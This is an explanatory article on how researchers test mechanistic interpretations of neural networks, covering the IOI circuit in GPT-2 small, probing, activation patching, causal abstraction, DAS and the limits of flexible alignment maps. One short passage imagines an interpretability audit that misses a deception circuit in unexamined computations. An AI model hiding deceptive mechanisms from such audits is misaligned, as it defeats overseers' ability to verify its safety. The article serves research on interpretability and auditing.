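# Validating mechanistic interpretations of neural networks when the true mechanism is unknown

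## What a mechanistic interpretation claims and why it is hard to check

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. It is usually compared to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where someone who has only the machine code tries to recover the logic the programmer wrote. The paper takes this comparison from the researcher Chris Olah. Developers of a neural network choose its architecture and training procedure but don't write its logic. Training adjusts the network's weights, which number in the millions or billions in a language model, until the outputs improve.

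A mechanistic interpretation is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what computation they perform. Checking such a claim would be easy with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the mechanism the network uses. Nobody has this knowledge for an ordinary trained network, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts which token comes next. As it processes the text, each of its components outputs numbers or vectors called activations. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the input.

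At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each layer as two additions. If h is the stream entering the layer, the attention heads first produce h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP then produces h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). If we ignore a rescaling step, the final stream is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs in every layer, so researchers can ask how much each component contributed.

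Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query for the position it writes to, and a key and a value for every position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value at that position. A head "attends to" a token when this weight is large. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

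A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Its nodes can be whole heads and MLP layers, or finer units called features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. Researchers turned to directions because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by having features share dimensions.

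Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small secondary networks used in an attempt to separate the shared features. An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, training pushes most of these to zero on any one input, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from the few that remain. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. Some information is lost when the vector is rebuilt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers put the output of an SAE with 16 million entries back into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

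### The indirect object identification circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). It remains a standard test case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies when GPT-2 small gets such sentences wrong.

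Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that the model runs a three-step algorithm. The model finds the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John), discards any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that is left. The paper attributes these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

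| Class of head | Where the heads attend in the example | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | From "and" back to the first "John" | Copy information about the name one position along |
| Duplicate Token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | From the second "John" to the "and" after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
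| S-Inhibition | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Varies from head to head | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

### Where and what

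The table contains two claims about every class. The first is that the computation happens in these heads and these connections, and the second is about what the heads compute. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's contribution along a chosen path with that head's contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference changed sharply, they counted the head as part of the circuit. This procedure, called path patching, locates a head without revealing its function.

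To identify the function of each class of heads, Wang and colleagues looked at attention patterns and designed further experiments for each class. The evidence for the Name Movers is strong. When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover attending perfectly to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for the Duplicate Token Heads is weaker. They attend to an earlier copy of the current token, even in strings of random tokens, but for lack of time Wang and colleagues did not analyze the weights to show whether the heads detect the match and copy its position. The Induction Heads have a different function here from the one earlier researchers named them for, and how they perform it is also an open question.

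The interpretation is also incomplete about where the computation happens. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads rather than MLP layers. In a preliminary check, removing any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The task therefore depends on something outside the 26 heads that the interpretation doesn't explain.

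Researchers can start with either of the two claims. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into components and then try to determine what role each plays, from concept-based work, in which they start with a role or a human concept and look for a component that matches. Both approaches lead to a claim that a particular part of the network performs a particular function, and good evidence for the location can make a doubtful function look better supported than it is.

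### Why nobody can check the claim directly

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the strange feature of the field that researchers know every weight, can compute every activation exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the system. They explain this with three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level is the goal, here naming the person who receives the drink. The implementation level is the physical workings, here matrix multiplications on a chip. The algorithm is the level between them. The weights give the implementation in full, but researchers have to infer the steps of the algorithm, such as "discard duplicates" in GPT-2 small.

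Matching the network's outputs also does not show that an interpretation is correct, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. The IOI task shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues describe its solution both as discarding the repeated name and as choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The two rules always agree on the paper's sentences, but they give different results if someone inserts "Mary was happy." between the clauses. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output, while the subject rule still gives "Mary".

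Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on 200 sentences of this kind. The average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, which still makes the right name about 8 times as likely as the wrong one. With a third "Mary" in the text it fell to 1.23. Neither rule fits these results well. Discarding repeated names should make John and Mary equally likely, and the subject rule should work as well as before. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that an extra mention of the indirect object made the model rate the wrong name as more likely in 23% of cases, against 0.4% when the extra mention was of the subject. Repetition clearly affects the model's output, as their circuit implies, but the three-step algorithm is at best an approximation. Their account of where the mechanism is located generalised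 better. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with some added connections from the extra words.

An explanation can also be convincing for reasons that have little to do with the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If developers train a text generator on explanations written by people and use it to explain another model's decisions, its explanations will sound right but may not describe how the model reached those decisions. The IOI algorithm is plausible partly because it is roughly the method a person might suggest for the task. A researcher who expects to find it can easily interpret a set of attention patterns as evidence for it.

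Circuit researchers now use "faithfulness" in a narrower, measurable sense, to mean how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces the full network's behaviour under a stated test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer. The IOI circuit has a high behavioural score, 87% by Wang and colleagues' measure, but rival explanations can get the same score, so its explanatory faithfulness remains an open question.

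The distinction matters in practice when someone offers an interpretation as evidence that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, though there may be one in the other 70%. A wrong account of the examined 30% would be just as misleading and harder to notice.

### From correlation to intervention

Without ground truth, the evidence for an interpretation varies in strength, and correlation is the weakest kind. The standard tool for finding correlations is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix and adds a constant to get a prediction. Someone studying IOI could train one on the residual stream at the last word to predict which name is the subject. If it succeeds,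 the information is present at that point, but the model may not use it. The information might be left over from earlier processing, with no later component reading it. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely took for granted that the model uses the information a probe finds.

A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the property anywhere. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on text classifiers that did not use a certain concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's main task, a probe for it scored about 50%, no better than chance. As the correlation in the data rose, so did the probe's accuracy, although the classifiers still did not use the concept. The probe was relying on features of the main task that correlated with the concept.

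A sufficiently flexible probe may also compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. A large difference, called high selectivity, suggests that the activations encode the property, but it does not show that the network uses it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues therefore reserve probes for generating hypotheses, which other methods then have to confirm.

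Most of those methods are interventions, in which the researcher changes an activation while the network is running and watches the output. One of them, amnesic probing, builds on the probe. If w is the direction a probe uses to decode a property, the researcher replaces the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which removes the part of h along w, and then measures how much worse the model performs. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 for properties such as part of speech. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews their results, which show that a property can be easy to decode and yet have no major effect on the model's behaviour.

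Barez and colleagues warn that amnesic probing can also mislead in two ways. Performance may stay the same after the information is removed because the model has a second copy elsewhere, or it may drop because the removal damaged something else that shared the same direction.

In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input. If the output shifts towards what the other input calls for, the activation carries information that the model uses. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it covers only what differs between the two inputs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching between a prompt about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy. This can show which activations matter for the choice between Paris and Rome, but not which ones make the answer a city, because both prompts call for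 a city.

The network may also respond to an intervention in ways that hide a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over. That small drop could be misread as evidence that the Name Movers hardly matter.

A clean effect from changing a component shows first of all that the component matters. To learn what it does, the researcher needs rival hypotheses that predict different results from the same change. Wang and colleagues ran one such test on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, which might pass on either the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they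 used sentences with a different name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large, so the heads evidently pass on a position. This result covers only the two signals that Wang and colleagues thought to separate, on sentences built from 15 templates.

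## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction extends the kind of test that Wang and colleagues ran on the Duplicate Token Heads to whole algorithms. A researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, names the part of the network that should hold each variable, and predicts how the output will change when a variable changes. Experiments can then contradict the claim that the network implements this algorithm.

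### Two ways to add three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The network might use a left-first algorithm, which computes s = a + b and then s + c, or a right-first algorithm, which computes t = b + c and then a + t. Both give the right total on every input, so we cannot tell from the network's ordinary outputs which one it uses.

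Each algorithm is a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. The network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and weights that determine the rules. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and recomputes everything that depends on it. Philosophers of science also use interventions to define causes. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

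In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a base input but gives one variable the value it has on a second input, called the source. Suppose the base is (1,2,3) and the source is (4,5,7). In the left-first algorithm, s changes from 3 to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. In the right-first algorithm, t changes from 5 to 12, so the output becomes 1 + 12 = 13.

The researcher then does the same to the network, running it on (1,2,3) while replacing the activations at one location with those from (4,5,7). An output of 12 supports the claim that the location holds a + b, and an output of 13 supports b + c. If the output stays at 6, the location holds nothing that affects this sum. This is activation patching, except that an algorithm now predicts the exact output.

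The choice of inputs matters because some inputs do not distinguish the two algorithms. Geiger and colleagues use the source (4,5,6) in their illustration, and with that source both algorithms predict 12. The predictions are the same whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source, which happens in 6.7% of pairs if all the digits are random.

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The table shows five swaps at one location, with invented network outputs.

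| Base | Source | Left-first prediction | Right-first prediction | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | (4,5,7) | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| (2,0,6) | (1,3,1) | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| (5,5,1) | (0,2,8) | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| (9,4,2) | (8,8,3) | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| (1,2,3) | (4,5,6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The left-first algorithm has an IIA of 80% (4/5). The right-first algorithm has an IIA of 20%, and its only success is on the pair for which both algorithms predict the same output. A complete test would cover all 1,000 × 1,000 ordered pairs of inputs. Even if the network followed the left-first algorithm perfectly, the right-first algorithm would score 6.7% at this location. When the output is only true or false, a wrong algorithm can match the network's output far more often, so an IIA score is hard to judge without knowing what a wrong algorithm would score.

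### The commuting condition

The general definition requires an alignment map, written τ, that translates a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. In the adding network, τ would convert the activations at the location in question to a number such as 9. A matching map translates an intervention on the activations into an intervention on the algorithm, such as "set s to 9".

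Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

τ(L with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, x is an input, and I ← i means setting the activations I to the values i. On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both sides give the same result for every input and every intervention that has a translation. Mathematicians say such operations commute. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) bring many published versions of the idea under one definition and call this equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction".

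How strict the condition is depends on which interventions count and who chooses the translation. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues proposed exact transformation, which requires the two routes to give the same result for a chosen set of interventions and lets the researcher choose separately how interventions in one model correspond to those in the other. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this is too permissive. If each model has only one possible input and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other.

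They also give a less extreme example, in which X₂ copies X₁ in one model and the two variables are independent in another. The allowed interventions set only X₁ in the copying model, but set both variables to the same value in the independent model. The results always agree, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the copying model.

Beckers and Halpern closed these gaps with a series of stricter definitions, in which τ itself determines how the interventions correspond. Interpretability researchers adopted the strictest one, constructive abstraction, which divides the low-level variables into groups that do not overlap. Each high-level variable depends only on its own group, and a remaining group can hold whatever the high-level model ignores. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a simpler model of an election with 99 voters keeps only the vote totals of three blocs of 33. Such a summary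 is legitimate only if nothing else about the group matters. For example, three variables cannot be merged into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

For a neural network, the groups are sets of neurons. A network can agree exactly with an algorithm if someone designs its weights to do so. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) describes a small network built by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and the network agreed with the algorithm on all 6,561 combinations of inputs for swapping one intermediate variable and all 531,441 for swapping both.

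Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this well, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. It requires three choices: a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarities. IIA is the case where the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average.

These choices can change the verdict. One of the paper's examples approximates addition with an adder that uses only multiples of ten. If we round both numbers down to a multiple of ten, the adder gives the true sum, also rounded down, unless the last digits carry, in which case it is off by 10. Carrying happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest error instead, which here is 10. An average such as IIA can similarly be high even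 when the algorithm always fails on a small class of inputs.

IIA compares only final outputs, and interchange interventions use only activations that the network produces on some real input. The definition of constructive abstraction concerns the results of interventions and does not require each step of the algorithm to match a separate piece of the network. Lorenz and Tull propose a stronger version that requires this, but they leave open how often typical examples would satisfy it.

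Geiger and colleagues argue that this framework covers most of the field's methods, including path patching, sparse autoencoders and causal scrubbing (a test in which researchers resample every activation that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable). The framework gives these methods a common vocabulary but does not make any particular result more reliable.

### The first tests on a trained language model

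In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from Google, on logical reasoning about pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether a premise such as "every baker eats no bread" entails a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had generated the correct labels with an algorithm that works out the relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the sentences. That algorithm was a natural hypothesis about what a successful network might compute. After training, BERT was right on 88% of new examples, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, was right on 46%.

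For each variable in the algorithm, the researchers tried a limited number of locations in BERT. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They did not expect every swap to match the algorithm, so they searched for the largest subset of examples within which every swap did. For almost every variable, BERT's largest subset contained a substantial share of the examples. The LSTM's subsets were much smaller.

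They also required each set to contain at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer. Without this rule, a location that the network ignores could pass, because swapping it doesn't change the output and the algorithm may predict no change either. The rule is weak because one such pair is enough, but the problem it addresses recurs in more recent work.

Probes could decode the relation between the two object phrases (such as "no bread" and "no bread") at nearly every location the researchers tried, and subtracting accuracy on a control task did not qualitatively change this. But swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations, which is direct evidence that much of the information a probe can decode does not affect the output.

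### Distributed alignment search

With the 2021 method, the researchers had to try locations one by one, and they assumed that each variable has its own set of neurons. If a variable lies along a direction that involves many neurons, swapping individual neurons can fail even when the algorithm is correct.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network rotates them by 20 degrees:

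h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. If h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q, then replacing h₁'s value on the base input "false, true" with its value on the source input "true, true" should change the output to "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs "false".

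The algorithm is correct, and the failure comes from the assumption that each variable has its own neuron. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the x₁ coordinate and then restoring the original rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is 0.08 above the threshold, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation for a network where nobody knows it. For one variable and one layer, it works as follows.

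1. The researcher chooses how many dimensions, k, the variable may occupy and starts with some rotation matrix R.
2. The researcher picks a base and a source, and uses the algorithm to compute the output that should follow from swapping the variable.
3. The network runs on both inputs. The researcher multiplies each of the two activation vectors by R.
4. The first k coordinates of the rotated source vector replace those of the rotated base vector.
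5. The inverse of R turns the mixed vector back into ordinary activations, and the network finishes its run.
6. The researcher compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and uses gradient descent to adjust R so that the two agree better.

The cycle repeats over many pairs, updating only R while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Steps 3 to 5 replace h_base with h_base + WWᵀ(h_source − h_base), where the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen subspace. The part of h_base outside that subspace doesn't change. The relevant IIA is measured on pairs not used to learn R.

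Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA on two tasks. One was hierarchical equality, this time with a network that had learned the task from examples. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence entails another when they differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The proposed algorithm for this second task has one intermediate variable, which records whether one word entails the other.

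Two different mechanisms produced the same score. In the equality network, the subspace for "the first two objects are equal" did not break down into separate representations of the objects, so the network had computed the relation itself. In the language model, the subspace for "this word entails that word" broke down into a representation of each word, so the model had stored both words but not yet compared them.

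The adding network has the same ambiguity. If a location holds a and b separately, swapping it gives 12, as it would if the location held their sum. Perfect IIA shows that the location contains enough to determine the variable and that the output depends on it in the predicted way. To find out whether the network has already computed the variable there, researchers also have to search for the values it is computed from, as Geiger and colleagues did.

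Another reason for caution is that DAS searches for whichever subspace gives the best score. Restricting the search to rotations matters because an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit a network. Even with rotations, a swap can sometimes produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

### Language models with billions of weights

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights that follows written instructions. In their Price Tagging game, the prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca has to classify the amount as inside or outside the range. A model could, for example, check the lower and upper limits separately, or measure how far the amount is from the middle of the range.

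The researchers wrote down four candidate algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. At each training step, they took two prompts, swapped the true-or-false intermediate values in the algorithm, swapped the corresponding rotated dimensions in Alpaca, and updated the rotation to bring Alpaca's output closer to the algorithm's. They used Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many dimensions the variable needs. The design's strength is that it applies the same search to all four candidates, so if DAS could fit anything, all four would score well.

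*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports DAS scores for a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. The prompts are multiple-choice questions such as "The sky is blue. What color is the sky?", followed by four lettered colours. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the matching colour and then looks up the letter at that position. When the researchers searched every layer with DAS, the average IIA over five runs was 92% for the position and 87% for the letter.

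The search took about eight and a half hours, because DAS had to learn separate rotations for each layer. The paper's main contribution is PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport), a faster way to decide where to search. PLOT first records how each swap affects the output. The effect is measured as the difference between the original and new answers for a variable in the algorithm, and as the change in output probabilities for a location in the network. PLOT then matches variables to locations with similar effects using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing up two collections with the smallest total mismatch.

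The researchers can swap the best-matching locations directly or repeat the matching at a finer scale, going from whole layers to directions within a layer. They can also use PLOT only to choose the layer and then run DAS there. In the table, "PLOT alone" is the version without DAS that scored best on each task.

| Task | Method | IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | DAS at every layer | 99.7% | 184 seconds |
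| | PLOT alone | 99.3% | 4 seconds |
| Adding 4-bit binary numbers | DAS at every step | 99.1% | 55 seconds |
| | PLOT alone | 93.6% | 20 seconds |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 99.1% | 15 seconds |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | DAS at every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
| | PLOT alone | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 minutes |

PLOT is most useful as a guide for DAS. On Gemma, using it this way cut the running time by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The case for using PLOT alone on a language model is weaker, because a simpler method that learns which directions to swap scored 85.7% on the same task in 15 minutes.

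The two DAS searches on Gemma also found the answer letter in different places. In the one run for which the paper lists locations, the full search chose 512 dimensions in layer 20, while the search guided by PLOT chose 128 dimensions in layer 24. Their average scores for the letter were almost identical, at 87.0% and 86.9%. The residual stream can carry the same information through several layers, so a high score does not identify the one place where a variable is stored. Chang and colleagues write that high IIA supports a match on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

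### What an imperfect score means

An IIA of 80% or 90% has several possible explanations. The algorithm may be right and the rotation slightly off, or the algorithm may describe the network on most inputs and fail completely on the rest. Or the location may hold only part of the variable, and that part often gives the same answer as the whole.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show that such a score can mislead. They trained GPT-2 small to judge statements of the form "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a simple comparison and is true half the time. They used DAS to look for the final answer inside the network and found a location in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%. The location tracked only C, though with that score it could easily be mistaken for an early, slightly noisy copy of the answer.

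A short calculation shows why the score was so high. Suppose we swap C alone, with base and source drawn independently. If C is true in the source, both the network and the algorithm output "true". If C is false in the source, the network's output depends on "A and B" in the base, while the algorithm's prediction depends on "A and B" in the source. These agree in five cases out of eight. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, for a location that contains no information about A or B.

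Li and colleagues propose a method for identifying the inputs on which an interpretation holds. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its mistakes do not count against the interpretation, and find a candidate location with DAS or plain patching. They then link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted results, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. This builds on the 2021 search for sets of BERT examples with no failed swaps. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which tests whether the grouping extends beyond the inputs they examined.

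In the logic task, the inputs split according to whether "A and B" was true. The researchers inferred that their algorithm needed "A and B" as a separate variable. They added it, found a location for it, and repeated the procedure at an earlier location, where the inputs split by A. This gave the full structure "(A and B) or C". The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" gives the same answers through different intermediate steps, but the swap results fit "(A and B) or C" better.

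The method's results on pretrained models vary in strength. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers looked for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city and nothing else about it. They used a version of DAS that also penalises changes to other attributes, such as the country. The IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. When they grouped the cities, they found clusters of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

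Li and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of the subspace, which does not represent language in general. The 98% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping the language between two cities that share one should leave the answer unchanged. A subspace with no information about language would therefore pass too. The same applies to logic-task inputs where "A and B" is true, because their answer is always "true". A high score within a group is meaningful only if the group contains many swaps that should change the output.

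Their experiment with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct meets this requirement. The prompt lists ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question like "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and uses it to retrieve the name. The researchers swapped the whole activation vector at the end of the question in layer 15. Only 24% of input pairs gave the predicted results in both directions.

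Swaps worked when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, and mostly failed for the six in between. The successes were not automatic, because a swap should change the answer whenever the two positions differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found this pattern in 2025 by checking each position by hand, and the grouping method recovered it without any instruction to consider position. A classifier that used only position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. One that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%, which suggests that position is not the only factor in when the mechanism works.

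Most of the hypotheses in the paper have a single variable. Li and colleagues expect large groups with high IIA to be harder to find when several variables interact, because the errors in each variable add up.

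## Why causal abstraction needs limits on the alignment map

DAS uses only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that both solve a task, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100%. A perfect score under an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence about which of these algorithms the network uses.

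### The theorem and its assumptions

The alignment map in the theorem re-encodes each layer's activations as an equally long list of new coordinates, and it must be reversible. As in DAS, the researcher swaps some of the new coordinates and converts the result back to ordinary activations. The five assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
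2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. From every layer, each possible output is within reach, meaning that some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
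5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second and third assumptions are the most open to doubt, because some common network components discard information and a language model may in theory have tokens that it can never rank first. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

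The adding network from the previous section illustrates the proof. Suppose the network really follows the left-first algorithm, and we want a map under which it appears to follow the right-first algorithm, which computes t = b + c and then a + t.

We first re-encode the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input, like a serial number. This is easy because there are only 1,000 inputs and infinitely many real numbers. We then declare that the first coordinate stands for t. This is legitimate because we can work out t from the serial number. For example, if the serial number belongs to (4,5,7), then t is 12.

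Now we swap the first coordinate, with (1,2,3) as the base and (4,5,7) as the source. The result is a mixture of two serial numbers that no input produces, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. The right-first algorithm predicts 13, so we choose activations from which the network outputs 13, such as a point very close to the activations for (6,4,3). Because there are infinitely many such points, we can give each mixture its own and keep the map reversible.

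After we do this for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs, every swap has the predicted effect because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the map. The same procedure would work for the left-first algorithm, with 12 in place of 13.

A rotation has far less freedom. It moves all activations together and, for a layer of 16 neurons, has only 120 adjustable angles, so we cannot choose where it sends each mixture.

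### What flexible maps fit in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it does by running DAS with three alignment maps of increasing power. The identity map swaps individual neurons, the linear map is the usual one in DAS, and the non-linear map is a small invertible neural network.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which was more than 99% accurate. Two of the proposed algorithms compare the objects within a pair before giving the answer. One stores the result for both pairs, and the other stores it only for the first.

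The identity map generally scored worst. With the linear map, IIA for both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. A researcher could take this drop as evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. But with the non-linear map, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer.

A third algorithm, which stores the first object, scored about 50% with all three kinds of map. This was probably due to the size of the map rather than a limit on what flexible maps can fit. The non-linear map reached more than 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but stayed below 55% with 1.28 million. The network still held the information about the first object, but in a form that was hard to extract. By the third layer, the closest representations of inputs with the same two comparisons were only 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs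 with different comparisons.

On a network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80% for the algorithm with both comparisons, while guessing would score about 50%. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random network does not solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using a version of the IOI task and four sizes of Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB, as in "John and Mary … John gave a drink to Mary", or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

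Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four sizes, including the trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights. With random weights, all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The two small models scored lower after training than before it, possibly because training had confined their activations to fewer directions and made the input harder to recover.

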